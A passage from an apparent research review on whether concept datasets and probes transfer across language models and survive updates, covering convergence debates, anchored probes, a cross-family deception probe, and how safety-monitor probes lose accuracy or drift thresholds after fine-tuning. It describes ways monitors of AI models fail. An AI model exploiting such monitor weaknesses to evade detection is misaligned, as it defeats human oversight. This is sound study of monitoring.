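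*Can an old dataset still distinguish better methods from worse ones?* A dataset can have correct labels and still be a poor test, because every good method now scores near the maximum or because researchers have tuned their methods to it. Mueller and colleagues worried about such tuning, so they paired two heavily studied tasks with two that had received little attention, and kept some test data private. Researchers can check an old dataset directly by writing new examples of the same concepts and ranking the methods again. If the ranking stays the same, the old dataset still works and its long record of published scores is worth keeping. If the ranking changes, that would be a reason to use new examples, though not necessarily new concepts.

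Researchers could test whether a list narrows the search by planting a behaviour in a model and asking one team to work through an existing list while another searches freely. Kempf and colleagues ran the free search on two such models. Both of their methods detected that a Qwen model gave risky financial advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model assumed its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever appeared in its answers. A team whose list included the user's gender would at least have known to look for it in the activations. If lists usually catch what free searches miss, that is a reason to keep them. If free searches keep finding confirmed, safety-relevant concepts that no list contains, discovery should come first. And if people can fill most of the gaps by thinking about what a new model might do, as with probes for whether a model knows it is being tested, they may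 only need to update the list by hand.

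## Whether different models represent the same concepts alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, purposes or types of input differ. This is the best-known version of the representational convergence hypothesis, which supports reusing old concept lists. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

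### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared models by looking at neighbours. They ran the same inputs through two models and, for each input, listed the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each model. The nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of the two lists that matches:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbour lists for input $i$ in models A and B. If each list has ten entries and four appear in both, that input contributes 0.4. The measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so the models can have different widths and coordinate systems.

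Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more alike than weaker models did. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours (the items represented most similarly to a given item) it shared with the vision models. This overlap was highest for CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, but it fell after further training to classify images. A specialised successor may therefore resemble other models less than its predecessor did.

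Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Each task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the data, so a model that performs many tasks has fewer options left. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, whereas two small ones may reach different approximations. If this is right, the representations of successive generations of models should become increasingly similar, making old labels easier to reuse. Huh and colleagues also recognised that models with different inputs may never converge completely, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

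### The 2026 dispute

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. The problem is worst for global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate CKA, researchers subtract the average activation from every activation, then take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table of similarities per model, $K^A$ and $K^B$, and CKA measures how well the tables match:

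$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional. Every pair of inputs counts, including pairs that are far apart.

Width can inflate some similarity scores. With few inputs and many dimensions, two unrelated sets of activations have a CKA well above zero, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions per input. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) regardless of width, which is about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth also inflates scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, so the highest score can be high by chance.

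Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They matched each image with a random caption, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero point, $\tau$:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

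Two replies appeared in autumn 2026. One, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers the whole set of inputs and depends on the size of each similarity. The paper therefore introduced a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. This measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs). Agreement between the trees also grew with capability after the correction. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to match as well flattened the growth, both for trees and for neighbour lists.

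Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the trees reveal much global structure, because about 88% of the links that two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour. Their main objection is to the correction. If a small language model scores 0.40 with a zero point of 0.30, and a larger model from the same family scores 0.50 with a zero point of 0.45, the corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the ranking reverses. That would be fair if the zero point measured the effect of chance in the layers that produced the high score. However, Shi and colleagues found that the zero point follows the layers whose activations vary in the most directions, and those may be different layers.

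The correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, CKA still grew with model size after the correction in all four families they tested. But two of those families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally as models grow.

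Neighbour overlap also depends on how researchers measure it. With ten neighbours per input, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap between vision and language models of 0.091 on 256 images but 0.0085 on 16,384. At least part of the drop occurs because the ten nearest images in a larger collection are much closer together, which makes the test stricter. In the BLOOMZ model family, scaling the activations differently made both CKA and neighbour overlap fall with model size instead of rising.

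For reusing an old label set, agreement between models about which examples are neighbours matters more than agreement about exact distances. If a new model keeps most examples of a concept near one another, a refitted probe has a good chance of separating them from the rest. The old probe may still fail because it relies on particular coordinates. Comparisons between language and vision models are also rather indirect evidence about successive language models, which have more in common. Studies that follow features or probes from one language model to another are more useful here.

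### Features that change during training

A single model can change how it represents a concept during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked this in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers released many checkpoints. They tested subject–verb agreement, which means choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural subject. Accuracy rose from near 50%, the level expected from guessing, to above 90% by the time the model had trained on four billion tokens, then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion.

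Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder on activations from three checkpoints, at one, four and 286 billion tokens, so that all three shared one dictionary of features. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall at each checkpoint if they set that feature to zero. They then divided each estimate by the sum of all three. A feature with shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, for example, had most of its effect at the first two checkpoints.

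That feature responds to the word ending "-ists", as in "capitalists", and another early one responds to the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". At four billion tokens, the important features included one for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By the end, they included one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". These two had 99% and 82% of their effect at the last checkpoint, although accuracy had levelled off long before. The model apparently moved from recognising particular word pieces to recognising grammatical groups, without getting much better at the task.

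Suppose a researcher had described the "-ists" feature at one billion tokens and added the description to a concept list. The description would still be correct for the texts, and a probe could probably still find the ending in the finished model's activations. But the list would poorly explain how the finished model chooses its verbs, because it would include an ending that now matters little and omit the grammatical groups that replaced it. The researcher could not tell this from the model's accuracy, which stayed steady, or from the labels on the sentence pairs, which would still be correct.

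BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way during training. Early on, it had a feature for main verbs in English only. At later checkpoints, important features often worked in several languages. One responded to relative pronouns ("who", "que") in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, European languages came to share more of their most important features, again with little change in accuracy. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. An "English main verb" label from an early checkpoint might therefore be too narrow for a later feature, while a label based on one grammar for all languages would be too broad for Hindi.

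These results come from models with around a billion parameters, one middle layer and one area of grammar. People also had to judge what each feature responds to, and features from very early checkpoints were harder to interpret. Comparing checkpoints within one training run makes it easier to attribute the changes to training, but it doesn't cover the changes in data, tokenizer and architecture that usually come with a new generation of models.

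Even in a fully trained model, the direction that represents a concept can change from one layer to the next. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ran the same labelled pairs for 17 concepts through 29 models. Henry identified the layers around a peak in how well the labelled examples separate, then compared the concept's direction at the first and last of those layers. The average similarity was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Estimation error alone would have given about 0.97. The labelled pairs worked on every model unchanged, but a direction from one layer was often a poor match for another layer of the same model. Researchers who compare two models therefore need to match layers carefully or use a method that doesn't require choosing layers.

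### Stitching two models together

Model stitching is a more direct test of compatibility. Researchers run text through the early layers of one model, translate the activations, and feed them into the later layers of another model, which produce the output. Huh and colleagues trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined image classifiers this way in 2015. If the combined model works with only a simple translation, the two models must represent similar information in a similar form.

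Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran ordinary web text through Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and fitted a translation in each direction between the first model's activations at layer 20 and the second's at layer 33. Each translation multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The training minimises the error of each translation and encourages the two to undo each other. It needs no concept labels.

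Next-token loss, where lower is better, was 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. When processing began in the 9B model and finished in the 2B model, the loss was 2.73, 8% worse than the 2B model alone. In the other direction, it was 3.28, 39% worse than the 9B model alone. The larger model's late layers evidently need information that the smaller model doesn't supply, or that a simple translation can't put in the right form.

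The translations can also carry interpretability tools from one model to the other, with mixed results:

- **SAEs:** Translated SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the target. In the move from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the share of variation they failed to explain went from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the reason is that a translated SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.
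- **Steering:** Chen and colleagues translated directions that make Gemma reply in a given language. Some worked nearly as well as directions found on the target model itself, while others hardly worked. More common languages tended to do better.
- **Probes:** They tested these on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Across eight datasets, a probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model directly.

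A probe can work on translated activations despite the poor stitching loss because it only needs the translation to preserve one property, while the larger model's late layers use everything in the activation to predict the next word. The probe test also translated activations from the larger model to the smaller one, the direction that lost less in Gemma.

On a pair of GPT-2 models, Chen and colleagues separated structural features, which stay active when someone rewrites a sentence with the same grammar but a new topic, from semantic features, which don't. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A concept list made mostly of topics, like the one in AxBench, could therefore have a decent average score even if many of its concepts transfer badly.

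AxBench's results are consistent with this. When it translated directions between the two Gemma 2 models, they detected concepts as well as native ones but steered the model less well. Both studies stayed within one model family, whose members share a tokenizer and much of their training.

### Probes based on shared examples

Bakker and Louizos use anchored probes, which describe each input by how it relates to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. This avoids fitting a translation between models. The method comes from work on "relative representations" by Moschella and colleagues.

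To build an anchored probe, they first choose the anchors, usually 300 examples from the training data, and run them through the old model. For each anchor, they join the activations from all layers end to end into one long vector, so nobody has to pick a layer. They do the same for the input they want to classify, then calculate the angle between the input's vector $g(x)$ and each anchor's vector $g(a_j)$:

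$$r_j=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, one per anchor, and an ordinary linear probe learns to predict the concept from that list. Using the probe on a new model requires running the same anchors through that model once, without labels. New inputs then become lists of 300 angles in the same order, so the frozen probe can score them whatever the new model's width or depth.

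Suppose a probe scores an input by its angles to two anchors. The old model has two coordinates and places the anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An input at (1, 1) is at 45° to each. The new model has three coordinates and places the same anchors at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0) and the input at (0, 1, 1). Both angles are still 45°, so the probe gives the same score, although a probe trained on the old model's coordinates could not be used on the new model. If the new model instead placed the input at (0, 0, 1), the angles would be 0° and 90°, and the probe could give the wrong score.

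Bakker and Louizos tested whether a probe could read the correct answer to a multiple-choice question just before the model answered. They also tested whether a probe could predict, 128 tokens into a solution, that the model would get a mathematics problem right. They compared probes trained on the target model with probes from other models, and with one probe chosen, without using labels from the target, because it had transferred best among the other models. The table shows average AUROC, using the two-option version of each question set.

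| Task | Probe from the same model | Average of probes from other models | Chosen probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MATH (will the solution be right?) | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

In each type of task, the chosen probes kept an average of at least 85% of their AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing. For MATH, they kept 0.280 out of 0.318, or 88%. Safety monitoring, where probes had to detect unsafe answers, had the lowest average, at 85%. AUROC there fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one set of prompts and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

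The anchors are essential for transferring probes between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one will run on the other, but it performs no better than guessing. Anchored probes transferred well between these two models, and also from a small model to a much larger one. A probe from a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe. The reverse transfer failed, and even the small model's own probe reached only 0.682.

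However, when Bakker and Louizos set thresholds that allowed 10% false positives, the transferred probes lost more of their ability to catch positives than one would expect from their AUROC, especially on TruthfulQA and safety. A transferred probe may therefore still need a new threshold.

The safety results were also weaker on newer model families outside the original group. On one set of prompts, transferred probes scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. On the other set, the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0 to 4.8% of prompts, which was too few to score the probes reliably. A dataset can therefore also become outdated because newer models are safer, even if its prompts and its definition of "unsafe" are still usable.

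### A deception probe across three families

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, applied a similar method to lying, which matters more directly to safety. Nyoma asked three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) about 24 simple facts. The models answered honestly in one condition, and a role-play prompt told them to answer falsely in the other. The probe used each input's similarity to 48 neutral prompts at a single layer. Probes trained on one family and tested on another separated lies from honest answers with a mean AUROC of 0.933, and the six combinations ranged from 0.87 to 0.98.

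All the lies in that test came from the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe could have scored well by recognising the template, whose wording was the same for every model. Nyoma therefore trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. When both the model family and the kind of prompt changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821. This is good evidence that the probe had learned something beyond a single template, though both kinds of prompt told the model to deceive.

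The honest prompts were also shorter than the prompts for lies, so Nyoma added filler to make them equally long. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but performance dropped sharply in combinations with Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning the probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it isn't clear whether length had driven the original result or the filler caused a new problem.

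In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain why agreement between models can't settle what a probe has found. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a mental state that dogs usually cause may also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't show that the state represents dogs rather than "dogs or badly lit horses", and two people or two models can both have a state that responds to either. In Nyoma's first test, "lie" and "role-play prompt" always occurred together, so a second model that responds to the same combination doesn't help show which one the probe detects. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the system does with an internal state. Nyoma tried one such test on Qwen by adding the deception direction to honest runs. Eight attempts produced incoherent text and no convincing lies.

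### When the concept survives but the probe fails

The drop on TruthfulQA in the anchored-probe tests was mostly due to one model. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six on those questions, and probes from the other five models all performed near chance on its activations. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still worked well, so the model's activations did distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but not in a way the other models' probes could detect.

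A capable model produced an even clearer case, so weakness isn't the only cause. When Bakker and Louizos applied their mathematics probe to GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.524, barely above guessing, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785. Trivia probes from other model families had worked well on the same model, averaging 0.944 for correct answers. Unlike the models the mathematics probes came from, GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts. This may have contributed to the low score, but the experiment couldn't separate its effect from those of other differences in design and training.

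Despite the 0.524, GPT-OSS-20B does represent whether its solution is going well, and the old mathematics problems can still suit newer models. The same kind of problem, with new labels for GPT-OSS-20B's own solutions, was enough to train a good probe. Evidence that models are similar can justify trying an old concept list and old examples on a new model first, but not relying on the old probe, because similarity varies by task even between the same two models.

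A team can only be sure that a transferred probe works by testing it on labelled examples from the new model, and it could often use those examples to refit the probe instead. Transfer is most useful when labels from the new model are unavailable, for instance because its users' data is private, but then the team can't directly check for a failure like the one on GPT-OSS-20B. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the distance between new inputs and the anchors might serve as a warning. In their safety tests, transfer was weaker when real conversations lay further from the anchors than curated prompts did, but they haven't yet turned this into a way to predict failures.

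## Whether a probe stays accurate when its model is updated

Developers update models more often than they replace them. They compress a model to run it more cheaply or train it further on new data, and a probe attached to it keeps returning scores even if they are no longer accurate. This matters outside research because the work of Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how serious the risk is. Fine-tuning broke nearly half of the probes in one benchmark, but probes in another experiment kept working after much heavier training.

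### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the same probes, unchanged, on updated versions of those models. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt. They covered four concepts: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. For each concept, Duan used up to 1,000 labelled prompts, 70% for training and the rest for testing.

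The twelve updates included five kinds of quantization. The others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices that are added to them. Duan trained one LoRA for general instructions, one for safe refusals and one for removing personal information from text, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains the same kind of add-on on a model already quantized to four bits.

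Testing every combination at six layers, with five probes per layer, would have required 2,880 tests. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, which left 2,520.

Quantization did little harm. It lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 tests, and never to below 0.70, the level Duan counts as failure. LoRA caused drops of at least 0.05 in 43% of tests and QLoRA in 54%, and about 14% of probes failed after either one. Merging a LoRA into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the training rather than from how the model is run afterward. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them, which may be why only fine-tuning changed the activations enough to do much harm.

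The concept mattered almost as much as the update:

| Concept | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

The privacy probes were weaker to begin with, so a smaller drop was enough to count as failure, but that doesn't explain why they lost more accuracy. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, close to the wording of the text, and that fine-tuning may displace such details more easily than a broad idea like harmfulness. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to handle personal information differently. However, training on refusals left the refusal probes mostly intact, so changing a behaviour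 doesn't necessarily make its probe unreliable.

The high-stakes result deserves less weight because its prompts came from artificial templates. Excluding the high-stakes concept raises the share of big drops after fine-tuning to 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would lose accuracy without testing them on the updated model. The predictors used information such as the concept, the layer, the kind of update and how cleanly the probe separated its training examples. If a team could recheck only 30% of its probes, using the predictions to choose them would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods would. The predictions were least useful for a model that wasn't in the predictor's training data, where they barely improved on a table of past averages. That case is probably the most important one for a team with a new model,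 but it is also the hardest to assess because the study included only two models.

### Repairing the probe with old labels, or none

The labels were still good in most of these cases, since refitting the probes on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan then repaired probes without using any labels, by a method called realignment. It starts by running a set of unlabelled texts through both the old and the updated model and recording the activations at the same layer. Each text now has a pair of activations, and a matrix $A$ is fitted to turn the new one into the old one as closely as possible. When the updated model reads a new text and produces an activation $h'$, the old probe scores the translated version:

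$$s = w \cdot (A h')$$

In the two-coordinate example from the first section, where the positives moved from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the matrix would swap the coordinates. The old probe would then give the averages their original scores of 6 and 2. The method needs no labels because the probe already contains what it learned from them, but it requires activations from the old model, so a team has to keep that model or save its activations before switching.

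Duan tested realignment 216 times. The probe needed no repair in 105 tests, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The standard for repair was lenient. A probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, and in the main benchmark about 70% of probes with big drops had never fallen below 0.70. But the actual recovery was much better than the standard required. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under the experiment's three updates, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan paired the activations at random as a control, the probes got much worse, so the method depends on pairing activations from the same text.

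These repairs are strong evidence against discarding a labelled dataset because an old probe has failed. A team that collected new labels after seeing a privacy probe drop by 0.15 would have spent money unnecessarily, because its existing labels were still usable.

Refitting does not always work so well. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a version of OLMo-3-7B while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. The prompts listed several names, each with a task, then added distracting text and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. A probe trained before the reinforcement learning picked the right task 86.4% of the time at first and 71.4% by the end. Refitting the probe recovered only about half of that loss, raising the final accuracy to 79.2%.

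The labels cannot explain the decline, because the prompt states the right answer. The model may now represent the pairings less clearly, or in a form that a linear probe detects less accurately. The model's own answers also got worse during this training. But refitted probes showed no clear decline in another set of measurements on the same run, so the size of the permanent loss is uncertain.

### Large rotations with little loss

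Tsatsos tested a heavier update, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. This is a form of distillation, where one model learns from a stronger model's outputs. On each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect unsafe requests, then applied it unchanged to the distilled version and to the chat version released by the base model's own developer.

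The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both kinds contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos always tested a probe on a type of prompt that was not in its training data. The table gives the results for the distilled models, with the angle between the old and new concept directions.

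| Base model | Rotation | Old probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The concept direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by about 0.01 at most. In the chat versions, it turned by 17 to 34 degrees, and AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. These estimates are rough because they come from only 450 prompts, and an AUROC loss of 0.045 is still possible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, the results were similar in all four families, and none of the changes was large on a second set of prompts either.

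The rotation weakens the probe's signal only modestly. A probe measures only how far an activation lies along its own direction. If the concept direction turns away from the probe by an angle θ, the gap between the average positive and average negative examples along the probe's direction shrinks to cos θ of its full size. At 35 degrees, 82% of the gap remains.

To see what this does to AUROC, suppose that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

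$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The new probe on the distilled Llama model scored 0.930, which corresponds to a gap of 2.09. Multiplying by 0.82 gives 1.71, and an AUROC of 0.887. A rotation of 35 degrees should therefore cost only about 0.04, too little to count as a big drop in Duan's benchmark. A rotation of 60 degrees would take the same probe down to 0.77.

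The real probe scored 0.897, slightly better than this calculation predicts. In all four families, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle implied, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding.

The updated models were also slightly easier to probe. In all eight comparisons, a new probe on the successor beat the original probe on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052, which offset some of the loss from rotation. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly found that truth probes trained on later versions of OLMo-3 made fewer errors than those trained on the base model, regardless of the number of labels. An old dataset may therefore produce a better probe on an updated model than on the original model.

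Tsatsos also tested whether the safety direction was unusual by building 38 other directions in the same way from the XSTest prompts, using labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of these directions by similar amounts. A large angle therefore mostly shows that the model was distilled, and is little help in judging whether a particular probe still works.

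### Why the two studies found different losses

The two studies overlap less than they appear to. Duan used XSTest for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four, with a median change of −0.005. Both studies therefore found that most probes for roughly the same concept stayed accurate. Tsatsos didn't test privacy, which accounted for almost half of Duan's big drops.

The choice of layer may also have helped. Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the training examples, whereas Duan weighted all six layers equally. The damage Duan found was concentrated in particular combinations of layer and concept. Since a team would normally use its best layer, Duan's overall percentages may overstate the damage to a carefully built monitor.

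These differences do not explain everything. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals, and they found that anchored probes stay more accurate than standard ones under updates. According to Shire and Kim, the standard probes in that experiment lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average across layers, much more than Duan's refusal probes did. The amount and kind of fine-tuning probably matter too, but no one has varied them one at a time across these settings. Until then, good accuracy after one update is a weak reason to skip testing the probe after the next.

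### What a stable probe may be reading

A probe could also stay accurate after an update because it detects wording that gives away the label, the problem Garg raised about the probes on Llama-2-Chat.

Tsatsos checked for this with classifiers given only the text. On XSTest, the best of them used short sequences of letters and reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on the base models. XSTest is designed to make keywords unhelpful, so this is good evidence that the probes were using more than keywords.

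The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark from which Tsatsos took 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.640, and the four base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama-3.1-8B probe led by only 0.03, too little to be sure the difference was real. The base-model probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts, so they were partly detecting how dangerous a request sounded.

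After distillation, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38 to 68% of those harmless prompts. AUROC measures only ranking, so it did not reflect this large increase in false alarms. On OR-Bench, it changed by no more than about 0.04, and for two of the models it went up.

### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

Suppose that a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. Suppose also that scores on harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and the same spread. If an update raises or lowers every score by 1 and the team keeps its threshold, the results are as follows:

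| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, but a service with a million harmless requests a day would go from 10,000 false alarms a day to about 92,000. A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise, because users complain less about attacks that get through than about being blocked.

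The false-positive rate depends on both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores on harmless prompts. For a threshold $T$ and normally distributed scores, it is

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

An update that leaves the mean at 0 but increases the standard deviation to 1.5 would also raise the false-alarm rate, from 1% to about 6%. Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to such changes. A rise of 1 in every score multiplies false alarms by about nine at the 1% threshold, compared with about five at a threshold that originally flags 5% of harmless prompts.

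Shire and Kim measured these effects on 16 public updates of models with up to nine billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts on the earlier version of each model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the probes to the later version. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests.

The largest increase in the false-positive rate, mentioned in the first section, was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its first chat version. In that test, AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, which was its largest change in any of the 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests, but none of the 18 would have counted as a big drop or a failure under Duan's criteria.

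In one test, the scores moved the other way between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, much like the last column of the example, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A team tracking only AUROC would have had no reason to think its probe was now missing most harmful prompts.

The threshold failed most often in tests that started from a base model. Shire and Kim's first group had nine such tests, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In their second group of nine, which mostly covered later updates to chat models, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The four final training steps for OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, two open families of chat models, barely changed the rate. But the groups also differed in their data and in whether the prompts used the model's chat format, so the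 kind of update may not explain the difference.

General measures of similarity between the models were little help in predicting the rise in false positives. Centred kernel alignment, the similarity score described in the previous section, was at least 0.993 at every layer between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled. The models can arrange texts in almost the same way overall while harmless prompts shift slightly towards the threshold. Only 1% of harmless prompts were above the threshold to begin with, so a slight shift is enough to triple that share.

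Shire and Kim then tested whether changes in the average and spread of the scores could explain the new false-positive rates. In 90% of 63 tests across several layers, a calculation based on these two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change. In the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved, the calculation was that close 77% of the time, compared with 41% when it used only the average. Real updates can therefore change the spread of the scores as well as shift their average, so the simple example understates what can happen.

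### Resetting the threshold

The repair takes little computation. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model, scored them with the old probe, and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored at or above it. In the first group of nine tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In the example where every score rises by 1, the new threshold would be 3.326.

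The repair requires no new labels, but it does depend on old ones, because the team has to know that the stored prompts are harmless. This is a good reason to keep the examples from an old dataset even if the team expects to replace the probe. The prompts also need to resemble those the monitor will be used on. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the model was unchanged.

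Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the probe's original detection rate. For the first Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the change and 35.1% afterwards with the threshold reset, so the updated model was slightly harder to monitor at the same rate of false alarms. With the old threshold, the probe caught 79.1% after the update, but only because it flagged more prompts of every kind. For the other models in that group, detection after the reset was close to its original level or better.

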